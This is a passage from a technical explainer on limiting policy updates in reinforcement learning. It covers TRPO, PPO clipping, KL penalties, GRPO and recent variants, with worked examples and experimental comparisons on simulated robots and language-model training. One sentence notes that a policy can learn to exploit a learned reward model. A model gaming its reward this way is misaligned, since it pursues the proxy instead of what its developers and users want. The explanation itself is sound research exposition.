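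If the ratios for all actions, including unrecorded ones, stayed within the interval, the total variation distance between the old and new policies in each state would be at most ε/2, or 0.1. At γ = 0.99 the theorem guarantees improvement only when this distance is below about 0.005, so a policy with every ratio inside the interval could still exceed the limit by a factor of 20.

Schulman and colleagues describe the clipped objective as a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate. *PPO in the Fisher-Rao geometry* (2025) notes that the clipped objective is not a lower bound on the true change in return. For example, if the robot enters with probability 0.6, both ratios are at the edge of the clipping interval, so the clipped objective equals the surrogate, which overestimates the gain.

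Many implementations therefore also measure the KL divergence during the update and stop early if it grows too large, as the robotics textbook recommends. Stopping does not undo the step that made the divergence too large.

### An adaptive KL penalty

The PPO paper also describes a version that subtracts a penalty from the surrogate instead of clipping it:

average of r × A − β × KL(old ‖ new)

The KL penalty is closer to the theorem, although it uses the average KL divergence and a much smaller coefficient, β. No single β suits every problem, or even every stage of one problem, so the algorithm adjusts it after each update. If the measured KL divergence is more than 1.5 times a target, β doubles, and if it is less than the target divided by 1.5, β halves. With a target of 0.01, β stays the same when the measured divergence is between about 0.0067 and 0.015.

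Suppose the coin-tossing robot starts with β = 1 and maximises the penalised objective exactly at each update. Its probability of entering rises from 50% to 71%, with an average KL divergence of 0.031, so β doubles to 2. The next update raises the probability from 71% to 78%, with a divergence of only 0.003, so β returns to 1. Because β changes only after an update, the rule does not undo the first update's overshoot. Schulman and colleagues found that updates rarely missed the target divergence by much, and that the starting value of β mattered little because the rule adjusted it quickly. They preferred clipping, which did better in their tests.

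### Small steps and total drift

TRPO's constraint, PPO's clipping and the adaptive KL penalty all measure distance from the policy that collected the latest batch. After each update, the new policy becomes the reference point, and the next update can move just as far from it.

Small policy updates can quickly add up to a large change. For continuous actions such as a motor's torque, a policy often draws from a normal distribution whose mean the network sets. If the standard deviation stays fixed, moving the mean by m standard deviations gives a KL divergence of m²/2, so a limit of 0.01 allows a shift of about 0.14 standard deviations per update. TRPO's original robot-locomotion experiments ran for 200 updates. If every update moved the mean by the full amount in the same direction, the mean would end up about 28 standard deviations from where it started. The KL divergence from the first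 policy to the last would be 400, and the two policies would have practically no actions in common.

In this example, N equal steps in one direction produce N² times the KL divergence of a single step. If each step went up or down at random, the average divergence after 200 steps would be only 2, because most of the movement would cancel.

The trust region only keeps each update close to the policy that collected its data, so such drift is not a failure of the method. A learner that starts with random behaviour has to move far from it. But the per-update limit does nothing to preserve abilities that the starting policy already had.

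Language-model training often needs that kind of protection. There the policy is a model that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it has already learned a great deal before reinforcement learning begins. The reward may come from another model trained to predict human ratings, which the policy can learn to exploit. The usual remedy is a *reference-policy penalty*, which maximises

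expected reward − β × KL(new ‖ reference)

where the reference is typically the model from which training began. Among all possible policies, the best one for this objective multiplies the reference's probability of each response by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, and correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. With β = 1, the best policy under the penalty is correct only 23% of the time, however long training continues.

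A smaller β allows far more drift. If a policy does at least as well as the reference on the penalised objective, its KL divergence from the reference is at most its gain in reward divided by β. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.04, the bound for whole responses is 25, which would allow a model to always give an answer that the reference would give once in 70 billion attempts.

The reference-policy penalty also does not directly limit the size of a single update. Its gradient is zero when the policy equals the reference, so it has no effect on the first gradient step of training, and a later step can still be large.

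The penalty also reverses the order of the two policies in TRPO's KL divergence. The divergence is now infinite if the new policy takes an action that the reference never took, but limited if it drops actions. A policy that always enters has an infinite divergence from the coin toss in TRPO's order, but only 0.69 in the penalty's order.

### Moving the reference

Some training runs periodically replace the reference with the latest policy. In the example with β = 1, each reset allows the odds of a correct answer to grow by another factor of e. After five stages the model is correct 94% of the time, the same as if it had trained once with β = 0.2. When the reference is reset this way, the KL penalty limits the change in each stage but not the total drift.

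In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a problem where the starting model often gives the best response, yet REINFORCE needs exponentially many steps to find a near-optimal policy, even with exact gradients and a penalty towards the starting model. The average reward rises throughout, but at first the probability of the best response falls almost to zero, and learning stalls. A penalty towards a fixed model must be weak to allow much improvement, and a weak penalty does not prevent this fall. If that model is instead reset to the current one at each stage, every stage can use a strong penalty because the improvements accumulate.

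Their guarantees for simplified versions of PPO cover policies that adjust weights on fixed features and choose a whole response as one action. The policy then doesn't affect which prompts it receives, so the surrogate's usual error from a shift in visited states does not arise. In this setting, the KL penalty instead keeps the gradient informative, and clipping reduces the sampling noise caused by large probability ratios.

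In practice, resets have been used to remedy stalled training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports runs in which scores levelled off while the KL divergence from the reference jumped, and its training procedure responds by resetting both the reference and the optimiser's stored state. It also describes a sudden drop in coding scores in one extended run. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns against resets when the reference is meant to preserve the starting model's abilities, and recommends a larger β or an earlier stop instead. As a compromise, *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a moving average of the policy's past parameters as the reference, so that the reference follows the policy with a delay.

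### How GRPO combines the two

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method for training language models, can limit both kinds of distance. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to avoid training a separate value network, which is usually about as large as the policy. For each question, the old policy generates a group of answers. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 16 of 64 answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. In the basic version, every token in an answer receives the same advantage.

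GRPO then maximises, averaged over tokens,

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ) − β × KL(new ‖ reference)

Clipping acts on the ratio r, which compares the new policy with the one that generated the latest batch of answers. The KL term penalizes distance from the reference policy. Earlier language-model training with PPO also used both, but it subtracted the KL penalty from the reward, so the penalty affected the advantages. GRPO puts the penalty directly in the objective. In iterative GRPO, the policy used for clipping changes with every batch, while the reference changes only at the start of each longer round.

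The effects of clipping and the KL penalty depend on the settings. Shao and colleagues used β = 0.04 and made only one update per batch. All ratios are 1 at that update, so clipping had no effect, and only the learning rate and the reference-policy penalty restrained the policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 16 minibatches per batch, so clipping could act after the first, but it set ε to 10, which gives an interval from −9 to 11 in the formula above. Because a ratio cannot be negative, clipping never applied to bad actions, and it applied to good ones only after they became 11 times as likely. The run used β = 0.001 and replaced the reference policy every 400 steps.

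Other versions remove or change the KL term. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it and keeps clipping, so nothing limits total drift. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trains small models from scratch, so there is no earlier model to preserve. It measures KL from the policy that collected the batch, which limits each update rather than total drift.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects GRPO's estimate of the KL divergence. The original estimate is accurate on average only if the tokens are sampled from the current policy, but they are sampled from the old one. The corrected estimate therefore weights each token by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the old policy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also excludes answers with negative advantages from the update when the current policy has moved too far from the policy that generated them.

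### The rules compared

TRPO, clipping and KL penalties all compare action probabilities in states, or texts, that appear in the data. They do not directly limit how the policy changes in other states, although any update can change it there because all states share the same network.

| Rule | What it restrains | Over which states | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO constraint | Average KL from the previous policy, up to a fixed limit | Recorded states, averaged | About ten Fisher-vector products per update, plus the line search |
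| PPO clipping | The incentive to move a recorded action's ratio beyond the interval | Each recorded state and action separately | Little beyond ordinary gradient steps |
| Adaptive KL penalty | Average KL from the previous policy, kept near a target over successive updates | Recorded states, averaged | Ordinary gradient steps, plus a KL calculation |
| Reference-policy penalty | Total drift from a fixed model, in exchange for reward | Prompts and partial responses in the training data | A second model to store and run on every response |
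| GRPO with both terms | The incentive to move far from the previous policy, and total drift from the reference | Prompts and partial responses in the training data | A reference model and several answers per question, but no value network |

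## Controlled experiments in fixed environments

Most experiments with TRPO and PPO use simulated robots or video games whose rules stay the same throughout training. Researchers can therefore change one part of an algorithm, hold the rest constant and compare the scores. Many of the robots run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, including the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and Humanoid, which has a whole body. The policy sets the torque of each motor and earns reward mainly for moving forward.

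### The first comparisons

The PPO paper's experiments date from 2017 and are history by now, although later studies mostly keep its preferred setting. Schulman and colleagues trained policies for seven simulated robots for a million steps each, with three random seeds (repeat runs that differ only in their random numbers). They rescaled the scores so that, for each robot, a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, and then averaged over all 21 runs:

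| Limit on the update | Settings | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | | −0.39 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target KL = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |

Clipping with ε = 0.2 scored 0.08 higher than the best adaptive KL penalty. Raising ε to 0.3 lowered the score below the best result from either the fixed or the adaptive penalty. TRPO's designers had avoided a fixed penalty because they found its coefficient hard to choose, but on these robots the fixed penalty scored about 0.7 for every β from 1 to 10.

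The score of −0.39 comes largely from one robot, HalfCheetah, which ended up far worse than a random policy when trained without a limit. If the other six robots had learned nothing and scored 0, HalfCheetah would have needed about −2.7 to produce that average, and if they did learn, its score was lower still. The unlimited version also took many gradient steps on each batch, as PPO does. The result is therefore evidence against reusing a batch without a limit, but it doesn't test the ordinary policy gradient, which takes one step per batch.

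Schulman and colleagues then compared PPO with tuned versions of TRPO and several other methods. PPO did better on almost all of the seven robots, but it had some advantage because they had chosen ε = 0.2 on the same robots.

"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compared PPO on 49 Atari games with A2C, a policy-gradient method that does not limit its updates, and ACER, a more complicated method that also learns from stored older data. Results for each game were averaged over three runs. PPO had the highest average reward over the whole of training in 30 games, ACER in 18 and A2C in one. Over the last 100 episodes, ACER led in 28 games, PPO in 19 and A2C in one, with one tie. PPO tended to learn faster, but ACER more often had the higher reward at the end. These counts don't show how large each lead was, and the Atari comparison did not include TRPO.

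### What the surrounding code contributes

PPO's standard implementation differs from TRPO's in much more than clipping. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) lists nine additions that the PPO paper barely describes or leaves out. For example, the code divides rewards by a running estimate of how much returns vary, lowers the learning rate during training, and sets the network's initial weights in a particular way. Most of these additions don't depend on clipping and work equally well with TRPO.

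Engstrom and colleagues first switched four of the additions on and off in all 16 combinations, on Humanoid and Walker2d, with five seeds and the best learning rate for each combination. Reward scaling, the falling learning rate and the initial weights each made a significant difference. They then crossed the two kinds of update step with the presence or absence of the additions. Each score below is an average over at least 80 trained agents:

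| Update step | Additions | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | No | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| PPO | No | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| PPO | Yes | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |

PPO as normally used, with the additions, outscores TRPO without them by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. Replacing only TRPO's update step with PPO's lowers the score by 56 points on Walker2d and raises it by 99 on Hopper and 88 on Humanoid. The additions therefore account for all of PPO's lead on Walker2d and most of it on the other two tasks.

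The gain divides differently between the step and the additions if the additions are made first. Replacing TRPO's step with PPO's then raises the score by 242 points on Walker2d and 47 on Hopper, but lowers it by 224 on Humanoid. The step and the additions interact, so neither has a fixed share of the gain. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the additions usually matter more than the choice between TRPO and PPO. The Hopper results clearly support this. The Humanoid results fit it less well, because the additions raised PPO's score by 132 points, while switching to TRPO's step would have raised it by 224.

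TRPO with the additions has by far the best Humanoid score, but it was also tuned more extensively. Engstrom and colleagues searched for its best combination of additions and let its KL limit change during training, while PPO kept the standard set. *Simple Policy Optimization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later large-scale study by Andrychowicz and co-authors (2021) also found that PPO depends heavily on such details.

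Engstrom and colleagues also removed clipping while keeping a tuned set of additions. This version scored 2867 on Walker2d, 2371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid. It scored 13% lower than full PPO on Walker2d and close to it on the other two. It beat the version that had clipping but no additions on all three robots.

This seems to contradict the score of −0.39 that the PPO paper reports without a limit. The learning rates probably explain much of the difference. The PPO paper's comparison varied only the settings for clipping and the KL penalty. Engstrom and colleagues searched for a new learning rate after removing clipping, and the best ones were one-fifth to one-eighth of PPO's. They also capped the length of the gradient. A low enough learning rate can evidently provide much of clipping's benefit, at least when it is tuned for each robot.

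### Large ratios with a small average KL

Engstrom and colleagues also measured how far each update moved the policy on Humanoid. With or without the additions, PPO's largest probability ratio was consistently above 1.2, the upper end of its clipping interval, but the mean KL divergence stayed well below 0.07, the limit they chose for TRPO on this robot. The results looked similar on new runs that were not used in the update.

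There is no contradiction here, because the largest ratio comes from a single action and the mean KL is an average over the whole batch. In the PPO paper, the first update on Hopper had a KL divergence of about 0.02. A policy with normally distributed actions reaches that value by shifting its mean by 0.2 standard deviations in every state. Suppose it does so, and the batch has 2,048 actions, as in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments. The most extreme action in the direction of the shift will typically lie about 3.4 standard deviations from the old mean. Its ratio is then

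e^(0.2 × 3.4 − 0.02) ≈ 1.9

About 31% of the ratios fall outside the interval from 0.8 to 1.2, although their average distance from 1 is only 0.16. A small, uniform shift in the policy is therefore enough to push many ratios outside the limit.

The low KL divergence does not show that clipping kept the policy close to the previous one. The agents in these measurements used the best learning rates from a search, and the additions changed the pattern even though the objective was the same. KL divergence rose over the course of training without the additions, but with them it peaked about halfway and then fell, as one would expect from a falling learning rate. The limit of 0.07 is also seven times the one used in the original TRPO experiments.

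### Repairs to clipping

Wang and colleagues proved in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that clipping bounds neither the ratio nor the KL divergence. In their training runs, the ratio reached 40 in some tasks, according to Xie and colleagues. Wang and colleagues' fix, *rollback*, gives the flat part of PPO's objective a slope. Once a good action's ratio passes 1.2, the objective starts to fall, so the action's own gradient pulls the ratio back. Another version stops rewarding further change based on the KL divergence in the state instead of the ratio. Either way the limit is still soft, because other samples can push harder in the opposite direction.

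Clipping can also be too tight. *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019), by the same group, argued that it confines the policy to a region too small for new behaviour. This affects rarely taken actions most, because the allowed change is proportional to an action's old probability. With ε = 0.2, an action at 50% can rise to 60% before its gradient disappears, while an action at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. The rarer action would need 22 updates to reach 50% if it rose by a fifth each time.

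The two limits differ greatly in KL divergence. With two actions, moving from 50% to 60% gives a KL divergence of 0.020, while moving from 1% to 1.2% gives 0.0002. A KL limit of 0.020 would let the rare action rise to about 4.5% in a single update. The group therefore sets the clipping interval from a KL limit, which makes the interval wider for unlikely actions. If a rare action is the best one, training is then more likely to find it before the policy settles on another.

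### Four recent replacements

Xie and colleagues' method, SPO, replaces clipping with a penalty on the squared distance of the ratio from 1. For each recorded action it maximises

r × A − |A|/(2ε) × (r − 1)²

This expression peaks at r = 1 + ε for a good action and at r = 1 − ε for a bad one. PPO's gradient becomes zero at these points, whereas SPO's reverses and pulls r back towards the interval more strongly the further r moves outside it.

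The method in *PPO in the Fisher-Rao geometry* uses a similar penalty but weights it by the action's old probability:

r × A − π_old(a | s)/(2τ) × (r − 1)²

For a finite set of actions, this amounts to penalising the squared change in each action's probability. If we ignore the requirement that probabilities add up to 1, the best new probability is the old one plus τ × A, where A is the action's advantage. With τ = 0.1 and A = 0.5, an action gains five percentage points whether it started at 1% or at 50%. The penalty therefore doesn't disadvantage rare actions as clipping does.

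According to the accompanying proof, this update never lowers the return, whatever the value of τ, if the advantages are exact and the policy can change separately in each state. The new policy's expected advantage is then zero or more in every state, so, as with policy iteration, no limit on the step is needed. The guarantee does not extend to the neural networks in the experiments.

Trivedi, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?* that KL divergence can be small on average while a few probability ratios are huge. They instead measure the overlap between two policies by adding up √(old probability × new probability) over all actions. The overlap is 1 for identical policies and 0 for policies with no action in common. If the coin-tossing robot raises its probability of entering the workshop from 0.5 to 0.75, the overlap is 0.966. For small changes,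 the KL divergence is about four times the overlap's shortfall from 1, so apart from scale, the two measures differ only for larger changes.

The first method, BPPO, replaces r in PPO's objective with 2√r and clips √r instead of r, so large ratios count for less. The same ε also gives a wider interval for r than in PPO. At ε = 0.2, √r can range from 0.8 to 1.2, so r can range from 0.64 to 1.44. The second method, BTRPO, drops the clipping and subtracts a penalty of β × (1 − √r)². Despite its name, it doesn't use TRPO's conjugate-gradient calculation or line search.

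Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Guidance, Global Impact*, keep PPO's clipping and add a penalty with an unusual shape:

η/2 × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)²))

Liu and colleagues' method, GTR, uses a penalty that pulls the policy towards its older version. The pull is strongest at a ratio of about 1.7 and fades almost to nothing at higher ratios. This is meant to limit small, aimless drift without holding the policy back when it is moving to a different way of behaving. GTR also averages the penalty over several recent versions of the policy, because the version that collected the batch becomes outdated as training passes over the same data repeatedly.

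The table compares the methods' gradients with respect to r for a recorded action with an advantage of +0.5 and an old probability of 0.2. A positive gradient raises the action's probability, and a negative one lowers it. The table omits BTRPO because the strength of its downward pull depends entirely on β. The GTR row uses a single reference policy and η = |A|/ε, the value Liu and colleagues chose for control tasks.

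| Method | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ε = 0.2 | +0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| SPO, ε = 0.2 | +0.25 | −0.75 | −4.50 |
| Fisher–Rao PPO, τ = 0.1 | +0.30 | −0.50 | −3.50 |
| BPPO, ε = 0.2 | +0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| GTR, ε = 0.2 | +0.25 | −0.97 | −0.09 |

At a probability ratio of 3, SPO pulls the policy strongly back toward the old policy, while GTR exerts almost no pull. GTR's clipped term is flat at that ratio, so it doesn't push the action's probability any further either, and any additional movement has to come from updates on other samples.

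### How the replacements perform

Xie and colleagues changed only the objective in a PPO implementation to produce SPO, then trained both on six MuJoCo robots with five seeds. With a three-layer policy network, PPO had the higher return on three robots and SPO on the other three. With seven layers, SPO had the higher return on all six. PPO's return fell on every robot when the network got deeper, in one case from 5323 to 1003, while SPO's rose on five.

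The largest batch average of |r − 1| in each training run never exceeded 0.2 for SPO. With the small network, PPO's maximum stayed below 0.23 on four robots, and PPO outperformed SPO on three of them. On the other two robots, PPO's maximum reached the thousands, and SPO outperformed PPO. With seven layers, PPO's maximum exceeded 100 on every robot. SPO's advantage therefore appears mainly where PPO fails to keep its ratios close to 1.

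The learning rate was the same at every network depth, so PPO might have performed well with a lower one, as the version without clipping did in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments. In a separate test on Atari games with a much deeper image-processing network, reducing ε to 0.1 did not help PPO. SPO also scored best on nearly all summary measures in a ten-seed comparison with seven other methods, including Wang and colleagues' repairs. Its ratios still deviated from 1 by far too much for the improvement theorem to apply. An average deviation of 0.19 means a total variation of about 0.095, nearly 20 times the theorem's limit at γ = 0.99.

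The Fisher–Rao experiments are smaller but have 12 training runs for each environment and setting. *PPO in the Fisher-Rao geometry* reports normalised scores summed over environments and over two settings of each method. PPO leads by 5.4 to 4.4 on five MuJoCo robots and by 5.8 to 5.6 on six Atari games. Walker2d accounts for the whole MuJoCo gap, with PPO scoring 1.26 and the Fisher–Rao method 0.21.

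When the researchers lowered τ more than a hundredfold on Walker2d, the new method almost matched PPO's best result. They concluded that the new method is more sensitive to τ than PPO is to ε. One likely reason is that with continuous actions, the old probability in the penalty becomes a probability density, which has no natural scale. For six motors with independent normal noise, reducing the standard deviation from 1 to 0.3 multiplies the density at the mean by about 1,400. The same τ can therefore produce a negligible penalty early in training and an overwhelming one later.

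BPPO beat PPO on five of the six MuJoCo robots that Trivedi and colleagues used, and its mean score was about a third higher. They trained nine seeds on each robot and averaged the middle half of the runs, which reduces the influence of outliers:

| Robot | PPO | TRPO | BTRPO | BPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1471 | 817 | 1169 | 1294 |
| HalfCheetah | 3451 | 2819 | 3299 | 3856 |
| Hopper | 618 | 913 | 929 | 1322 |
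| Humanoid | 148 | 205 | 110 | 1099 |
| Inverted pendulum | 977 | 993 | 980 | 997 |
| Walker2d | 1765 | 1077 | 1397 | 2697 |
| Mean | 1405 | 1137 | 1314 | 1878 |

BPPO had much less of an advantage in other environments. On five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of simulated bodies, BPPO averaged 396.1 and PPO 395.8. On four Procgen games, whose levels a program generates at random, TRPO had the best score in two, BPPO in one, and BPPO and PPO tied in the fourth. Those runs had only three seeds.

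The wider clipping interval may explain part of BPPO's success. Trivedi and colleagues recommend values of ε similar to PPO's, 0.1 to 0.2, which allow larger policy changes in BPPO than in PPO. They also tried 27 combinations of ε, batch size and learning rate on a task where an underpowered car must climb a hill. Only four combinations produced a positive return for either method. BPPO succeeded in two of them, both with ε = 0.2, and PPO in the other two, both with ε = 0.5. In one of the combinations where PPO succeeded, it scored 93 and BPPO scored −100. The winner of a comparison at a single ε would therefore have depended on the value chosen.

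Tests on a two-legged walker suggest that the strength of a limit matters at least as much as its form. PPO scored 101, and adding a KL penalty with β = 1 reduced this to −46. BPPO scored 94 alone and 150 with a KL penalty of β = 0.1. Several of the penalties kept all probability ratios close to 1, but the policies whose ratios stayed closest to 1 often learned very little.

Liu and colleagues mostly tested GTR on sequences of tasks. In one, the same body learned to stand, then walk, then run. In another, the agent cycled through HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid three times. GTR outperformed PPO, PPO with a KL penalty, and SPO, and they report peak performance up to 25% higher than that of strong baselines. All of these results come from three seeds.

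A preliminary experiment may help explain why PPO did badly. PPO could learn each of three levels of a Procgen shooting game from scratch, but its performance collapsed when it had to learn them one after another. Widening the clipping interval did not prevent this, so a narrow interval was probably not the cause. Adding a penalty on the squared distance of the ratio from 1, the same form as SPO's, helped, so at least in that game the improvement did not require a penalty that fades.

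The fading may matter more in Craftax, an open-world game in the style of Minecraft, where Liu and colleagues trained agents for a billion steps. The PPO agent learned to open chests early on but kept mainly mining. The SPO agent never changed its strategy. The GTR agent learned to open chests later than the PPO agent, then used what it found to hunt monsters, and ended with the highest return. The strong pull that kept SPO stable in Xie and colleagues' deep networks may have hindered it here.

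### Seeds, tuning and resets

Three seeds are too few for most of these comparisons. Even with at least 80 agents, Engstrom and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for PPO on Hopper ran from 2391 to 2632, or about 120 points either way. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so with the same spread between runs, the interval would be about 620 points either way for three seeds and about 360 for nine. Standard PPO and standard TRPO differed by 470 points on Hopper, so a three-seed experiment on that robot could easily have ranked them in the wrong order. Averaging over several robots reduces this risk.

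Running more seeds doesn't correct for uneven tuning. PPO scored 2513 on Hopper in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments and 618 in Trivedi and colleagues', a larger difference than either group found between algorithms on that robot. The two groups used different versions of the simulated robot, and their training runs may have differed in length, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Still, BPPO's winning score of 1322 is only about half of PPO's score in the earlier work. A new method can look good because the old one was poorly tuned, and researchers have more reason to tune their own method than its rival.

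Final scores are also weak evidence about the improvement guarantee, which concerns single updates. A policy that collapses halfway through training and then recovers can get the same final score as one that improves at every step. A collapse does lower an average over all of training, such as the one used for the first of the two Atari counts, but so does slow learning. A direct test of the guarantee would estimate the return before and after each update and compare the change with the surrogate's prediction. Engstrom and colleagues measured ratios and KL divergences during training, which does not test the guarantee.

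Recovery is also unusually easy in these environments. When Hopper falls over, the simulator ends the episode and resets the robot upright, in nearly the same position it started from before. A bad update loses some reward and training time, but the robot can always start again. The scores therefore don't measure how the methods would perform if a fall were permanent.

The simulated physics is also the same for every policy. Even in Liu and colleagues' sequences, tasks change on a schedule that doesn't depend on what the agent has done. These experiments can compare ways of limiting an update when the surrogate's error comes from new states and noisy estimates, but none uses an environment that changes in response to the policy.

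## Comparisons in language-model training

Text generation fits the proofs' assumption of a fixed environment unusually well. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) uses the usual description, in which the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far and the action is the next token. The transition function adds that token to the text, whatever the policy. The reward, such as 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem, usually comes only at the end of the response, with no discount for delay.

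Without a discount, γ is 1, and the earlier bounds break down because they divide by 1 − γ. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version for responses of up to T tokens:

J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L′(π) − 2ξT(T − 1)D²

Here μ is the policy that generated the recorded responses, π is the new policy, L′ is the surrogate's estimate of the gain, and ξ is the largest absolute reward. D is the largest total variation distance between the two policies' next-token probabilities after any text.

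As in the general theorem, the surrogate's error comes from changes at one token combining with changes at later ones. A response of T tokens has T(T − 1)/2 pairs of tokens, and each pair adds at most 4ξD² to the error. The estimated gain is at most 2ξD per token, or 2ξTD in total. The bound can therefore guarantee improvement only if

D < 1/(T − 1)

The limit is about 0.001 for a thousand tokens, so the update may move at most 0.1 percentage points of probability after any possible text. The limit is about 0.00006 for 16,384 tokens, the maximum response length in most of Qi and colleagues' larger runs.

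They also prove a second bound, with a penalty of 4ξ times the expected sum of the total variations over a response. For long responses this penalty can be much smaller, but it is linear in the size of the step and always at least twice the estimated gain, so the bound limits how much harm an update can do without guaranteeing that any update helps. Choosing between practical rules therefore requires experiments.

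### A rare token and a common one

PPO and GRPO measure how much the policy has changed using only r, the recorded token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The total variation distance between the two policies' next-token distributions after a given text is half the average of |r − 1| over tokens drawn from the old policy, so the recorded token gives only one noisy estimate of it.

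Qi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two tokens. Suppose an update raises a good token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01. The ratio is 100, so clipping removes the token's gradient, although less than 1% of the probability mass has moved. If another update lowers a bad token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.808, just inside the usual interval. The gradient therefore keeps lowering that token's probability, although 19% of the probability mass has moved. Earlier work on control tasks had identified the same problem with rare actions, but a language model has far more of them. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) adds that rare tokens are often the exploratory ones.

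Qi and colleagues' method, DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimization), replaces the limit on the ratio with a limit on the divergence between the next-token distributions of μ and π given the same preceding text. It removes a token's gradient when the divergence exceeds a threshold δ and the gradient would push the ratio further from 1. Calculating the divergence over the whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so the standard version treats all tokens other than the recorded one as a single alternative. The total variation is then the absolute change in the recorded token's probability.

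In the example, this change is 0.0099 for the rare token and 0.19 for the common one. Qi and colleagues used a threshold of 0.15 in their small-scale tests, which allows the first change and stops the second, but most of their larger runs used 0.2, which allows both. The KL version, with a threshold of 0.05, allows only the first change in every run, because the KL values are about 0.009 and 0.18.

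The two-way comparison never overestimates the true divergence but can greatly underestimate it. If the recorded token keeps its probability while the other tokens' probabilities change, the measured divergence is zero. A version that tracked the 20 most likely tokens performed about as well as the two-way comparison in the one setting where Qi and colleagues tried it. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) points out that DPPO, like PPO, still uses the recorded token's ratio to decide whether an update moves the policy further from the one that generated the data. Like clipping, DPPO does not pull the policy back, so updates on other tokens can still carry it past the threshold.

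### Two programs, two policies

In large training systems, one program writes the responses and another calculates the gradients. Even with identical parameters, rounding and implementation differences can lead the two programs to assign different probabilities to the same token, a problem called the *training-inference mismatch*. If the writing program gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the training program gives it 0.00013, the ratio is 1.3 before any update. Qi and colleagues measured the mismatch in a 30-billion-parameter model and found that the ratio fluctuated strongly for rare tokens, while the total variation was much more stable.

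Many implementations avoid the initial discrepancy by recalculating the old policy's probabilities with the training program and clipping against those. Every ratio then starts at 1, but the ratios no longer measure the distance from the policy that generated the data, and the bound depends on that distance.

Qi and colleagues tested the effect by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve at least occasionally, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy on them. Each batch contained 64 problems with eight responses each, and the model was trained for four gradient steps per batch. The researchers used low-precision arithmetic to make numerical instability easier to see.

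| Method | Limit | Reference for the limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance-weighted policy gradient | None | None | Collapsed |
| CISPO | Ratio used as a weight, capped at 3 | None | Collapsed earlier |
| MiniRL | Clipping | Recalculated probabilities | Collapsed |
| MiniRL with capped weights | Clipping, with weights capped at 3 | Recalculated probabilities | Collapsed earlier |
| DPPO | Total variation of 0.15 or KL of 0.05 | Writing program's probabilities | Stable, near-perfect accuracy |
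| DPPO, KL version | KL | Recalculated probabilities | Collapsed |

The two DPPO rows are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the reference. Using the probabilities from the program that generated the text also avoids recalculating them, which Qi and colleagues estimate takes about a quarter of the training computation. They do not name GRPO, which clipped ratios against those same probabilities, among the methods that collapsed in this test. The choice of reference may therefore matter as much as the choice between ratios and divergences.

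Further experiments tested how weak the limit could be and still stabilise the policy gradient. Blocking updates only for bad tokens whose probability had fallen by at least 0.5 was enough, but raising the threshold to 0.8 was not. At most about 0.5% of updates passed the 0.5 threshold. The policy can therefore remain stable with a limit thousands of times as loose as the theorem's, if that limit blocks the few updates that sharply reduce a likely token's probability.

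*Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* offers a possible explanation. The gradient of PPO's objective with respect to a recorded token's score (its input to the softmax) has size

|A| × π(1 − π)/π_old

while clipping is inactive. For a bad token that starts at 0.9, this is 0.10|A|. By the time its probability has fallen to 0.72, where clipping takes effect, the gradient has grown to 0.22|A|. Without clipping it would peak at 0.28|A| when the probability reached 0.5. So the push gets stronger as the token moves away from its starting point. The paper's alternative is to fit the policy to a calculated target, which makes the gradient shrink as the policy approaches it.

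Some mismatch remains even with the right reference. After each update, the training program copies the new parameters to the writing program, which produces the output users receive. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) argues that an update can improve the training program's policy and still make the deployed one worse. The bound guarantees improvement only for the new policy as the training program calculates it, and the writing program runs a slightly different policy.

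*How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) tested GRPO on text generated with emulated four-bit arithmetic. GRPO clipped ratios to between 0.8 and 1.28, but the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, was below half its normal level from step 72 onward. A correction based on the 256 most likely tokens prevented this collapse. There was only one run with the correction and one without, so the result shows that entropy can collapse despite clipping, but not how often.

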